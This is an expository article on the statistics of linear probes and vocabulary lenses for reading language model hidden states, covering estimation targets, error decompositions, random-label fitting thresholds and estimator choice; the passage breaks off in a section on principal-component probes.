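# Bias and Variance in Linear Probes and Logit-Lens Estimates of Internal Model Representations

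## What probes and lenses estimate

Linear probes and vocabulary lenses are methods for reading the internal state of a neural network, most often a language model. Partway through its computation, a model holds long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Both methods apply a linear map to such a list, multiplying the numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results, sometimes with an added constant. A probe produces a label, such as "true statement" or "harmful request", while a lens produces a ranking of words. Researchers use these readings to study how models arrive at answers. AI developers also use probes to monitor models in operation, because a linear map takes very little compute.

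Every reading from a probe or lens is an estimate, and it can be wrong for quite different reasons. Telling those reasons apart requires some background on a model's internal representations and on exactly what a reading estimates.

### Inside the model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To produce the correct answer, 8, the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that doesn't appear in the prompt.

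A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position, and at each position the model keeps one vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts out as little more than a code for the token itself. Then a stack of layers works on it, and each layer computes an update and adds it on:

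$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is that layer's computation. A hidden state, or activation, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it.

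The short formula doesn't show that part of each layer is attention, which copies information from one token position to another. In the spider prompt, the model produces its answer from the vector at the last token, "is". That word carries no information about webs, so attention in some layer must have copied the relevant facts there from the earlier words.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. For the spider prompt, "8" has the highest logit at the word "is".

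### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a label from a hidden state. For a yes-or-no label it computes a single number,

$$s = w^\top h + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state and $b$ is a constant, the offset. A high $s$ means yes. To find the weights, a researcher runs many labelled texts through the model, stores the hidden state from a chosen layer and position for each, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the scores agree with the labels. The model itself does not change. The score that counts is the one on held-out examples, which played no part in the fit, since a probe with thousands of weights can match its training labels by accident.

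*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides a good modern example of a linear probe. For one task, Wu and Wei paired short true statements with false versions, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". They fed each statement to a model, took one layer's hidden state at the last token, and fitted a logistic regression to these states with a penalty on large weights. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this probe has 3,584 weights. They tested each probe on 36,000 held-out examples and defined its error as 1 minus the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The error is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe.

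*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to 2015, when Köhn and Gupta and colleagues, in separate papers, trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation network. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network, each used to test whether that part of the model holds any information about a given factor.

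That wording slightly overstates what a probe measures, as Alain and Bengio's own results show. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the error of probes for the image's class fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks of equal width. Each block computes its output from the earlier ones, so it cannot hold more information about the image than they do. The error fell because the class became easier to extract with a linear map. Alain and Bengio also worried that probes with too many inputs could overfit until their results were meaningless.

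### Vocabulary lenses

A probe needs someone to choose a label in advance. A vocabulary lens uses the model's own vocabulary instead. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model, replaces all the remaining layers with a simple map, and then applies the ordinary unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $M_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ stand in for the missing layers, and "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies just before the unembedding. The result is a score for every token, and the researcher looks at the highest-scoring tokens.

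The three common lenses use different $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the hidden state. The tuned lens (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*) uses a matrix and an offset trained for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The Jacobian lens (Gurnee and colleagues) uses a matrix of derivatives, averaged over many texts, that describes how a small change in the hidden state changes the final layer at the same and later positions.

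The logit lens came first, in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. The largest version of the language model GPT-2 has hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its unembedding matrix contains about 80 million numbers. Although this matrix was designed only for the last layer, nostalgebraist applied it to the earlier layers and found guesses that were often wrong but sensible, and that gradually approached the final answer. For instance, an early guess after the words "model with 175" was "million". As nostalgebraist noted, a hidden state may contain information that does not look like scores over tokens, so a lens gives a partial view.

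### Four targets

The target of an estimate is the quantity it is meant to measure, which statisticians call the estimand. People use probes and lenses to estimate at least four targets, often without distinguishing them: whether a linear map can decode some label, what the model will output next, which intermediate concept the model is computing, and which direction in the hidden state it causally uses. A direction here means a weighted combination of the numbers in the hidden state vector.

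In the spider example, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at intermediate layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found "spider" among the top tokens. Whether that reading is correct depends on what the lens is meant to estimate.

| Target | Correct value for this prompt | Is "spider" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable label | For example, "arachnid: yes" | It fits, but decodability takes many prompts to establish |
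| Next output | "8" | No |
| Intermediate concept | Spider | Yes |
| Direction in causal use | A vector, which no word can settle | Unknown until someone alters the vector |

A method that does well on the second target can do badly on the third. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a two-step prompt in which the hidden step was Mars and the answer was "red". From 38% of the way up the model, the tuned lens returned "red". The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", and "red" only later. The tuned lens was therefore better at predicting the output, but the Jacobian lens was better at identifying the intermediate step.

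The larger comparison showed the same pattern. The tuned lens was the best predictor of the model's next token at every depth and the Jacobian lens the worst, but the Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate concepts most reliably on all six sets of test prompts. The inventors of the Jacobian lens assembled those prompts, so the size of its lead calls for some caution. The reversal itself is unsurprising, though, because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output.

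Queries that a model answers wrongly also help distinguish the two targets. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They read hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. At the position of "Imagine" and its counterparts in other queries, they recovered the intermediate entity in 46% of the queries that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly. They also recovered it in 46% of a set that the model got wrong, even though it could answer each half of those queries separately. For LLaMA 2 7B, the figures were 56% for correct answers and 41% for wrong ones. In both models, recovering the correct intermediate entity is weak evidence that the model will give the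 correct final answer.

The gap between the first and fourth targets has caused the most trouble. Belinkov calls it a main limitation of probing because the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, so a high score doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

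The remedy is to intervene, as Gurnee and colleagues did in the spider example. They swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, ran the remaining layers, and saw the top answer change from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. So "spider" was also a good reading for the fourth target, at least on that prompt.

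The same team got a mixed result when it gave the model passages in Spanish and set four kinds of task about them. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all four. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or use it in a further inference. For example, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the swap the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish text. There were only eight passages, and the swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model may have picked up the language from the unchanged passage. Still, lens readings of similar strength accompanied causal use in two tasks but not in the other two.

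The features a probe aligns with can also differ from those that most affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. They listed the 100 features most aligned with the probe and the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive, and only 12 features were on both lists. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On a held-out half of the data, the figures were closer, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the evidence for the ordering is stronger than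 the evidence for the size of the difference.

The mismatch between what probes can decode and what affects a model's output is not limited to truth probes. For relations between narrower and broader concepts, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear map could recover the broader concept in all four models tested, but the same directions often had little effect on the output of one, Qwen3 14B. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse in vision models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states, although transplanting those states changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but transplanting states did not change the answer.

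Probes can still find information that a model uses. Belinkov describes work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who nudged a language model's hidden states along a probe's gradient, which improved the model's grammar on tests of subject-verb agreement. Barez and colleagues point out that an intervention with no effect does not prove that the model ignores the information, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

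### When more data helps

If the target is clear but the readings are still poor, the remedy depends on the source of the error. Estimation error is the extra error from fitting a map on a finite sample, and it shrinks as more labeled examples are added. Approximation error is the error of the best map of the chosen kind, so it remains however large the sample is.

The difference matters when deciding whether to buy more labels. Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labels and found that the error fell at first and then levelled off at a floor, which was lower for larger models. Besides the single-token probe, they tested one that reads every layer at every token. With a million true/false labels, its error was still 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.056 on the largest (72 billion). More labels are worth buying when the error is far above the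 floor, but a team that has reached the floor would gain almost nothing from another hundred thousand and would do better to change the probe or the model. When either more labels or a larger model was clearly cheaper, Wu and Wei correctly identified the cheaper option from their fitted curves in 73% of cases.

A third problem is choosing the wrong target, which neither remedy fixes. More training text would bring the tuned lens closer to the model's final output, which is "red" on the Mars prompt.

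## How the total error divides into parts

After a team chooses a target and fits a linear map to predict it, the map's average squared error on new text exactly equals the sum of its approximation error, its estimation error and noise. This can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

### Squared error

Let $h$ be a hidden state and $y$ the target, with their averages subtracted so that the map needs no offset. Let $f(h)$ be the average of $y$ over all cases that share the hidden state $h$. No method that sees only $h$ can achieve a lower squared error than $f$. The best linear map, $W^*$, is the one a researcher would find with unlimited data, and $\hat W$ is the one they actually get from $n$ examples. On a new example, the fitted map misses by

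$$y-\hat W h \;=\; \underbrace{y-f(h)}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{f(h)-W^*h}_{\text{nonlinearity}} \;+\; \underbrace{(W^*-\hat W)\,h}_{\text{fitting error}}$$

To find $W^*$, set the derivative of the average squared error with respect to the map to zero. This gives

$$E\big[(y-W^*h)\,h^\top\big]=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W^*=\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The equation on the left means that the residual, $r = y-W^*h$, is uncorrelated with every number in $h$, and therefore with every weighted sum of those numbers. It could hardly be otherwise. If the residual rose and fell with some linear function of $h$, adding a little of that function to the map would reduce the error, and $W^*$ wouldn't be the best map after all. The same formula works when the target is a vector, as it is for a lens, because each row of $W^*$ is then a separate regression. (The Jacobian lens uses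 averaged derivatives instead.)

Now square the miss and average it. The noise averages to zero at every value of $h$, so its products with the other two parts vanish. The fitting error is a linear function of $h$, so its product with the nonlinearity vanishes too. What remains is

$$E(y-\hat Wh)^2 \;=\; \underbrace{E(y-f(h))^2}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{E(f(h)-W^*h)^2}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{E\big((\hat W-W^*)h\big)^2}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

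The residual of a linear fit contains both noise and nonlinearity. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) distinguish the two in *Models as Approximations, Part I* by their correlations with functions of $h$. Noise is uncorrelated with every function of $h$, while the nonlinearity is uncorrelated only with the linear ones. A more flexible probe can therefore recover the nonlinearity, but no probe on $h$ can recover the noise.

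The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because there can be noise even when a transformer's computation is fully deterministic. Attention in later layers brings in information from other token positions, so the hidden state at one position doesn't fully determine the final output. For a map that reads only that position, the undetermined part of the output counts as noise.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, draw the line in a different place. They compare a linear map on a frozen representation with the best prediction from the full input, so information that the representation has dropped counts as a permanent loss, $B$. For a representation of $k$ numbers and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error above the label noise is

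$$B+\frac{k\,(\sigma^2+B)}{n-k-1}.$$

$B$ appears twice in the formula because it sets a minimum error and also makes the map harder to estimate, as extra noise in the labels would. The formula is exact only when all the variables are jointly normal. In the paper's simulations, it understated the error on small samples of heavy-tailed data, which has more extreme values than a normal distribution produces.

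### An example with 100 coordinates

Suppose that $h$ has 100 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution, and that the target depends only on the first, with no noise:

$$y = h_1+\tfrac12\,(h_1^2-1).$$

The covariance of $y$ with $h_1$ is 1, because $E[h_1^2]=1$ and the odd powers of a standard normal variable average to zero. Its covariance with the other 99 coordinates is 0. Since $\mathrm{Cov}(h)$ is the identity matrix, the best linear map is simply $h_1$, and the residual is $r=\tfrac12(h_1^2-1)$. For a standard normal variable $E[h_1^4]=3$, so the approximation error is

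$$E[r^2]=\tfrac14\,(3-2+1)=0.5.$$

The target's variance is 1.5, so even the best linear map leaves a third of it unexplained.

Estimation error takes one more step. Least squares on $n$ examples misses $W^*$ by

$$\hat W-W^*=\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i r_i h_i^\top\Big)\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i h_ih_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

For large $n$ the second factor is close to the identity, which leaves an average of $n$ independent vectors $r_ih_i$. Each has mean zero, because the residual is uncorrelated with $h$. The expected squared length of such an average is the expected squared length of one vector divided by $n$:

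$$\text{estimation error}\approx\frac{E\big[r^2|h|^2\big]}{n}.$$

$|h|^2$ is the sum of the 100 squared coordinates. The 99 irrelevant coordinates are independent of $r$ and contribute $99\times0.5=49.5$. The first coordinate contributes $\tfrac14(E[h_1^6]-2E[h_1^4]+E[h_1^2])=\tfrac14(15-6+1)=2.5$, which brings the total to 52.

| Training examples | Approximation error | Estimation error, 52/n | Total |
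|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.552 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.0052 | 0.5052 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 |

The 0.5 does not change with $n$ because it depends only on the true function, the distribution of $h$ and the decision to use a linear map. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples removes nine tenths of the estimation error but less than a tenth of the total error.

*Random design analysis of ridge regression* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2011) derives the same expression for the effect of nonlinearity on a least-squares fit. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that, under fairly mild conditions on $h$, the true estimation error exceeds this expression by at most a remainder that shrinks faster than $1/n$. The remainder matters for small samples. In this example, an exact calculation gives an estimation error of about 0.057 at 1,000 examples and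 about 0.50 at 200, where the error is nearly twice $52/n$.

This example has no noise, yet two teams with different samples would fit different maps. Buja and colleagues illustrate the effect with two sets of five points drawn from one smooth curve. The best straight line differs between the two sets, although every point lies exactly on the curve. If the curve were a straight line, the two fits would agree. So the curvature that causes the error of 0.5 also causes the error of 0.052. Giving the probe one more input, $h_1^2-1$, would make the target exactly linear in 101 inputs, and 101 examples would then be enough to bring both errors to zero.

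The best linear map also depends on the text. Buja and colleagues show that it changes with the distribution of the inputs exactly when the true function is nonlinear. Suppose that on another kind of text $h_1$ averages 1 instead of 0, with the same spread. The best map there is $2h_1-0.5$, which again leaves an error of 0.5. Keeping the old map, $h_1$, would give an error of 1.75, and more examples of the old text would not reduce it.

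### Bias and variance are a different pair

People often treat approximation error as another name for bias and estimation error as another name for variance. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, found numerous sources that call the two pairs equivalent, and they prove otherwise. Imagine repeating a study many times with fresh samples and averaging all the fitted maps. Bias, for squared error, is the average squared gap between this averaged map and $f(h)$. Variance is how much the individual maps scatter around it. Brown and Ali show that

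$$\text{bias}=\text{approximation error}+\text{estimation bias},$$
$$\text{variance}=\text{optimisation error}+\text{estimation variance}.$$

Estimation bias is the error of the averaged map minus the error of the best map in the family. Estimation variance is the average error of a single best fit to the training data minus the error of the averaged map. The two add up to the expected estimation error, so some of the error caused by a finite sample can appear as bias.

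Regularisation is the most common cause of bias. Suppose a hidden state has a single coordinate $h$ with variance 1, and the target is $y=h$ plus noise. The true relationship is linear, so the approximation error is zero. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared weight to the summed squared error, which pulls the average slope down from 1 to about $n/(n+\lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With $\lambda=250$ and 1,000 examples, the slope is about 0.8 and the bias term is about $0.2^2=0.04$. With 10,000 examples, the bias term is about 0.0006.

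That decline depends on whether the software adds the penalty to the sum of the squared errors or to their average. Hsu and colleagues use the average, and under that convention a penalty of 0.25 holds the slope near 0.8 however many examples there are. A team could then see its error level off and wrongly blame nonlinearity instead of the fixed penalty.

Finite samples can create bias even without a penalty. Brown and Ali write that ordinary least squares is unbiased, so the two pairs coincide for this method. This is true if the inputs are fixed in advance or the true function is linear, but Hsu and colleagues note that with random inputs the average least-squares fit generally differs from the best linear map. For example, if $y=h^3$ and $h$ is a standard normal variable, the best slope is 3, but the average fitted slope is $3n/(n+2)$, which is 2.5 for ten examples and 2.94 for a hundred.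 This bias shrinks quickly as the number of examples grows, so in practice it matters much less than the bias from the penalty.

In the 100-coordinate example, the two pairs coincide because of a symmetry. Replacing every $h$ with $-h$ leaves the residual unchanged but reverses the error in the fitted map, so this error averages to zero over many samples. The 0.5 is therefore all bias, and the 0.052 is all variance.

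For some other methods, estimation bias can be negative. Brown and Ali fitted regression trees of increasing depth to synthetic data and found that the bias fell to zero after depth 6, although no single tree of that depth could match the true function. This is possible because an average of many trees can represent functions that one tree cannot. But an average of linear maps is still linear, and Brown and Ali prove a matching result for logistic regression, so the bias of a linear probe is never smaller than its approximation error.

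Optimisation error is the extra error from stopping before the training procedure has found the best fit to its sample. It is zero for least squares, which has an exact solution, but it can matter for maps trained by gradient descent. It can also be negative, because it is defined by comparing errors on new data, where stopping early sometimes gives a lower error than the best fit to the training sample.

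Labels can also introduce systematic error. Sudjianto and Burakov show that when a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs instead of real outcomes, the student's bias cannot fall below the teacher's. They tested this on 231,521 credit card complaints by predicting whether the customer would receive money. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities had the same decision cost as the teacher, while one trained on real outcomes had a decision cost 8% lower. The same risk applies to a probe whose training labels come from another language model.

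### What changes for classification

Most probes for yes-or-no labels use logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, a penalty on the probability that the probe gives to the wrong answer. The error still splits into three terms. The noise term is now the uncertainty about the label that remains once $h$ is known, and the other two are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. The best map no longer has a closed formula, but its residual (the label minus the predicted probability) is still uncorrelated with every linear function of $h$. Bias and variance also carry over, provided that one averages the probes' logits rather than their probabilities.

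Accuracy is harder to decompose. Approximation and estimation error keep their meaning, since one can still subtract the error rate of the best linear classifier from that of the fitted one. But the usual split into bias and variance fails, because scatter among the fitted probes can reduce the error as well as increase it. Suppose the right answer for some statement is "yes" and 60% of probes trained on different samples output "no". A single probe is then wrong 60% of the time on this statement, while the majority vote is always wrong. The same caution applies to Wu and Wei's error measure, which counts wrongly ordered pairs.

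The choice of loss can also greatly change the approximation error. In the 100-coordinate example, let the label be "yes" whenever $y$ is positive, which means $h_1$ is above 0.41 or below −2.41. A linear classifier with its threshold at 0.41 misclassifies only the lower region, which contains 0.8% of cases. The same linear map that leaves a third of the variance unexplained can therefore classify with more than 99% accuracy.

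### Separating the encoder from the probe

So far the network that produces $h$ has been fixed, but it may be the reason a linear probe does badly. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) extend the split to cover the network. They studied image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector, most of which learn without labels. A linear probe then uses the vector to predict what the picture shows. They split the error into four parts and estimate all of them without retraining the encoder, by changing which images they train and test the probe on.

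| Part | Cause | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The architecture can't do the task | Training error of a network of the same design trained with labels |
| Usability | Pretraining left the classes hard to separate linearly | The probe's training error, minus the approximation part |
| Probe generalisation | The probe had too few labels | Error on pretraining images withheld from the probe, minus the probe's training error |
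| Encoder generalisation | The encoder had too little pretraining data | Error on entirely new images, minus error on the withheld ones |

The first two parts add up to the error of the best linear probe on that encoder. Dubois and colleagues found that the approximation part was negligible across 169 encoders. Poor usability used to be the largest source of error, but that error fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalisation then became the largest source.

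When trained on all the labels, a linear probe was 76% accurate on the SwAV encoder and 74% accurate on the MSN encoder. With only three labelled images per class, accuracy fell to 37% on SwAV and 63% on MSN. SwAV had the lower usability error and MSN had the lower probe generalisation error, so the better choice depends on how many labels a team has.

An encoder that gave every image the same vector would leave the probe nothing to learn and nothing to overfit. If an encoder instead gave every image its own separate coordinate, the probe could fit the training labels perfectly but would not generalise at all. Real encoders lie between these extremes, and changing the number of coordinates moves them along that range. Dubois and colleagues cut the vector of an encoder called MUGS from 1,536 numbers to 384. Accuracy with all the labels fell only from 77.3% to 77.0%, while accuracy with three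 images per class rose from 49.6% to 57.9%.

In Sudjianto and Burakov's jointly normal setting, this kind of cut, from $d$ inputs to $k$ at a permanent loss of $B$, lowers the total error as long as the sample is smaller than $d+1+\sigma^2(d-k)/B$. For example, with noise variance $\sigma^2 = 1$, going from 1,000 inputs to 100 at a loss of 0.1 helps when there are fewer than about 10,000 examples.

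The four-part split doesn't fully separate the information an encoder lacks from the information a linear probe fails to extract, because both contribute to usability error. Encoders trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image have high usability error, but they do well when researchers fine-tune the whole network. This suggests that much of the information is present in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

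The estimates also require the probe's training data to come from the encoder's pretraining data. This is a serious obstacle for language models, because researchers usually assemble their labelled statements separately. A probe's training error approximates the best possible error well only when there are far more examples than weights. In the 100-coordinate example with 1,000 examples, the training error would be about 0.45, lower than any linear map can achieve on new data.

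## Estimation error in linear probes

The gap between training error and true error can be far larger than in the 100-coordinate example. A probe with enough weights fits its training labels perfectly even if those labels are random. Wu and Wei's probe on a 7-billion-parameter model has 3,584 weights, and many teams have only a few hundred labelled texts to fit that many weights.

### Fitting random labels

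Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways a linear classifier can split $N$ points into two classes. The result is best known from a paper Cover published the next year, and several mathematicians had proved versions of it earlier. For a classifier with $d$ adjustable numbers, the count is

$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

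The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. The proof adds one new point to the $N$ old ones. Every split of the old points that was possible before is still possible with the new point on at least one side. Both sides are possible if a boundary that makes the split can pass through the new point. This requirement leaves one fewer adjustable number, so $C(N,d-1)$ splits meet it. Therefore $C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1)$, and applying this repeatedly gives the sum.

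A straight line in a plane has two weights and an offset, so $d=3$. For four points, the formula gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings as ones a line can produce. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that put one diagonal pair of corners in each class.

Dividing $C(N,d)$ by $2^N$ gives the probability that a linear classifier can fit random labels perfectly. It equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin, which is exactly one half at $N=2d$. For Wu and Wei's probe, $d$ is 3,585 counting the offset, so the probability drops steeply around $N=7{,}170$.

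| Training examples | Chance of fitting random labels perfectly |
|---|---|
| Up to 3,585 | 100% |
| 7,000 | 98% |
| 7,170 | 50% |
| 7,340 | 2% |

Perfect accuracy on 5,000 training texts is therefore no evidence that the hidden states encode the label. (Control tasks, which deliberately train a probe on random labels, put this fact to use.)

Cover also asked when the training examples determine the class of a new point. A point is ambiguous if two classifiers that both fit the training examples perfectly put it in different classes. With random labels and a large $d$, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are two examples per weight, and one in nine still is at ten examples per weight. Real labels make the problem easier than it is in Cover's analysis, which ignores the tendency of real classes to form clusters and of training procedures to place the boundary midway between them.

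The figure of 7,170 also assumes that the hidden states spread out in all 3,584 dimensions. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that general position usually fails for data with low-dimensional structure. They prove that the number of achievable splits then depends on how many dimensions the points span. If a set of hidden states lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, a probe could fit random labels on only about 1,000 of them.

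Uneven classes lower the number of weights per example at which a probe can fit its training labels perfectly. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, studied logistic regression on normally distributed inputs. With balanced random labels, they recovered Cover's threshold of one weight per two examples. When 90% of the labels were in one class, the threshold fell to 0.255 weights per example, so 3,584 weights could perfectly fit about 14,000 examples. This matters for probes that detect rare events such as harmful requests. A real relationship between the inputs and the labels lowers the threshold further.

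Ordinary logistic regression also fails when it can fit the training data perfectly. Once a set of weights classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights makes every prediction more confident and reduces the loss. No finite set of weights minimizes the loss, so the weights keep growing until the software stops.

### Inflated weights

Logistic regression can produce very inaccurate weights even when a finite solution exists. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 examples with 800 inputs each. The labels came from a true logistic model, so the approximation error was zero, but the fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average. For inputs with no effect on the label, the weights had a standard deviation of 4.75, while textbook formulas predict 2.66.

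The inflation occurs because the fit uses chance patterns in the 800 inputs to separate the training classes better than the true weights could, so larger weights fit the training data better. The probe is therefore overconfident on new text. For example, a true probability of 90% corresponds to a logit of 2.2, and multiplying this by 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 96%.

This bias comes from the finite sample, not from nonlinearity, and it disappears as the number of examples per input grows. With 10 examples per input instead of 5, the inflation was 1.17. A larger study with the same ratio doesn't help. Sur and Candès found inflation of 1.170, 1.169 and 1.168 with 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples when the number of inputs grew in proportion. A probe with 3,584 weights would need about 36,000 examples to reach a ratio of 10. The inflation at that ratio also depends on how strongly the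 inputs predict the label.

Multiplying all the weights by 1.5 does not change the ranking of texts, so AUROC stays the same. It matters when a monitor acts on the probe's probabilities, because it changes them. The extra scatter in the weights is worse because it changes the direction of the weight vector, and therefore the ranking.

### Choosing an estimator

The simplest remedy for scatter is to estimate less. The difference-of-means probe takes the average hidden state of the "yes" examples and subtracts the average of the "no" examples:

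$$w=\bar h_{\text{yes}}-\bar h_{\text{no}}.$$

Each weight in a difference-of-means probe is the difference between two averages, so its variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, and the probe cannot fit chance patterns across many inputs. However, it also ignores real correlations between inputs. Suppose that the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and that a hidden state has two coordinates, $h_1=y+e$ and $h_2=e$, where $e$ is standard normal noise. The class averages differ only in $h_1$, so even with unlimited data the probe uses only $h_1$ and is right 84% of the time. Subtracting $h_2$ from $h_1$ would remove the noise and give 100% accuracy.

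Logistic regression can find it, but learning the correlations takes a lot of data because 3,584 coordinates have about 6.4 million distinct variances and covariances. A ridge penalty on large weights gives a compromise. With a very strong penalty, the probe's direction approaches the difference of means. As the penalty weakens, the probe uses the correlations more and its variance rises.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, tested how much penalty strength matters. Their method standardises each coordinate, fits ridge logistic regression with several penalty strengths, selects the one with the highest validation accuracy, and refits. They compared it with a fixed penalty and with the difference of means on six language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets, including true and false statements about cities, hate speech and sarcastic headlines.

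| Estimator | Mean accuracy at the best layer | Mean accuracy over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge logistic regression, tuned penalty | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Ridge logistic regression, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 74.7% |

The fixed penalty was equivalent to the default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, so a team that keeps the default may lose three points of accuracy. A nonlinear method, xRFM, reached 86.4% at the best layer, so on these datasets tuning the penalty improved accuracy as much as switching to a more flexible probe.

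The averages combine tasks with very different results. On the statements about cities, all three estimators reached about 99% at the best layer of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On hate speech, the same model's best layer gave 75.9% with the tuned penalty, 68.3% with the fixed default penalty and 70.2% with the difference of means. The default penalty was so weak on this task that ignoring the correlations, as the difference of means does, worked better than fitting them.

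Gao and colleagues also measured how much each probe's direction changed across 20 refits, each after dropping a random 20% of the training and validation data. They compared the weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and averaged it over the layers for each model and dataset. The median across 18 combinations was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. The difference of means was more stable than either. The tuned probes were also more stable than xRFM, but that comparison is uneven because the xRFM directions were in standardised coordinates and the others were in raw ones.

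These cosines are higher than a team should expect with fresh data, because any two of the 20 refits shared about 80% of their examples. For a direction that is a simple average over examples, a cosine of 0.90 with this much overlap corresponds to only about 0.5 between probes fitted to two separate samples. The conversion is rough for logistic regression, but shared examples raise the cosine there too.

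### Using fewer inputs

Giving the probe fewer inputs also reduces variance, as it did for the MUGS image encoder. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) provides a theory for one way of doing this. A first stage finds the $m$ directions along which unlabelled data vary most, called principal components. A second stage fits ordinary least squares to $n$ labelled examples using only those components. In their model, with normally distributed inputs and one direction of unusually high variance, the error in the weights has three parts:

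- **Missing signal** is the part of the true weights that the fit can't recover, because the first stage discarded it or there are too few labels.
- **Leaked signal** comes from discarded directions that are correlated with retained ones, which then receive weight they shouldn't have.
- **Variance** comes from label noise and from the remaining effect of the discarded directions.

The variance equals the size of that combined noise multiplied by

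$$\frac{m}{n-m}\ \text{ if } m<n, \qquad \frac{n}{m-n}\ \text{ if } m>n.$$

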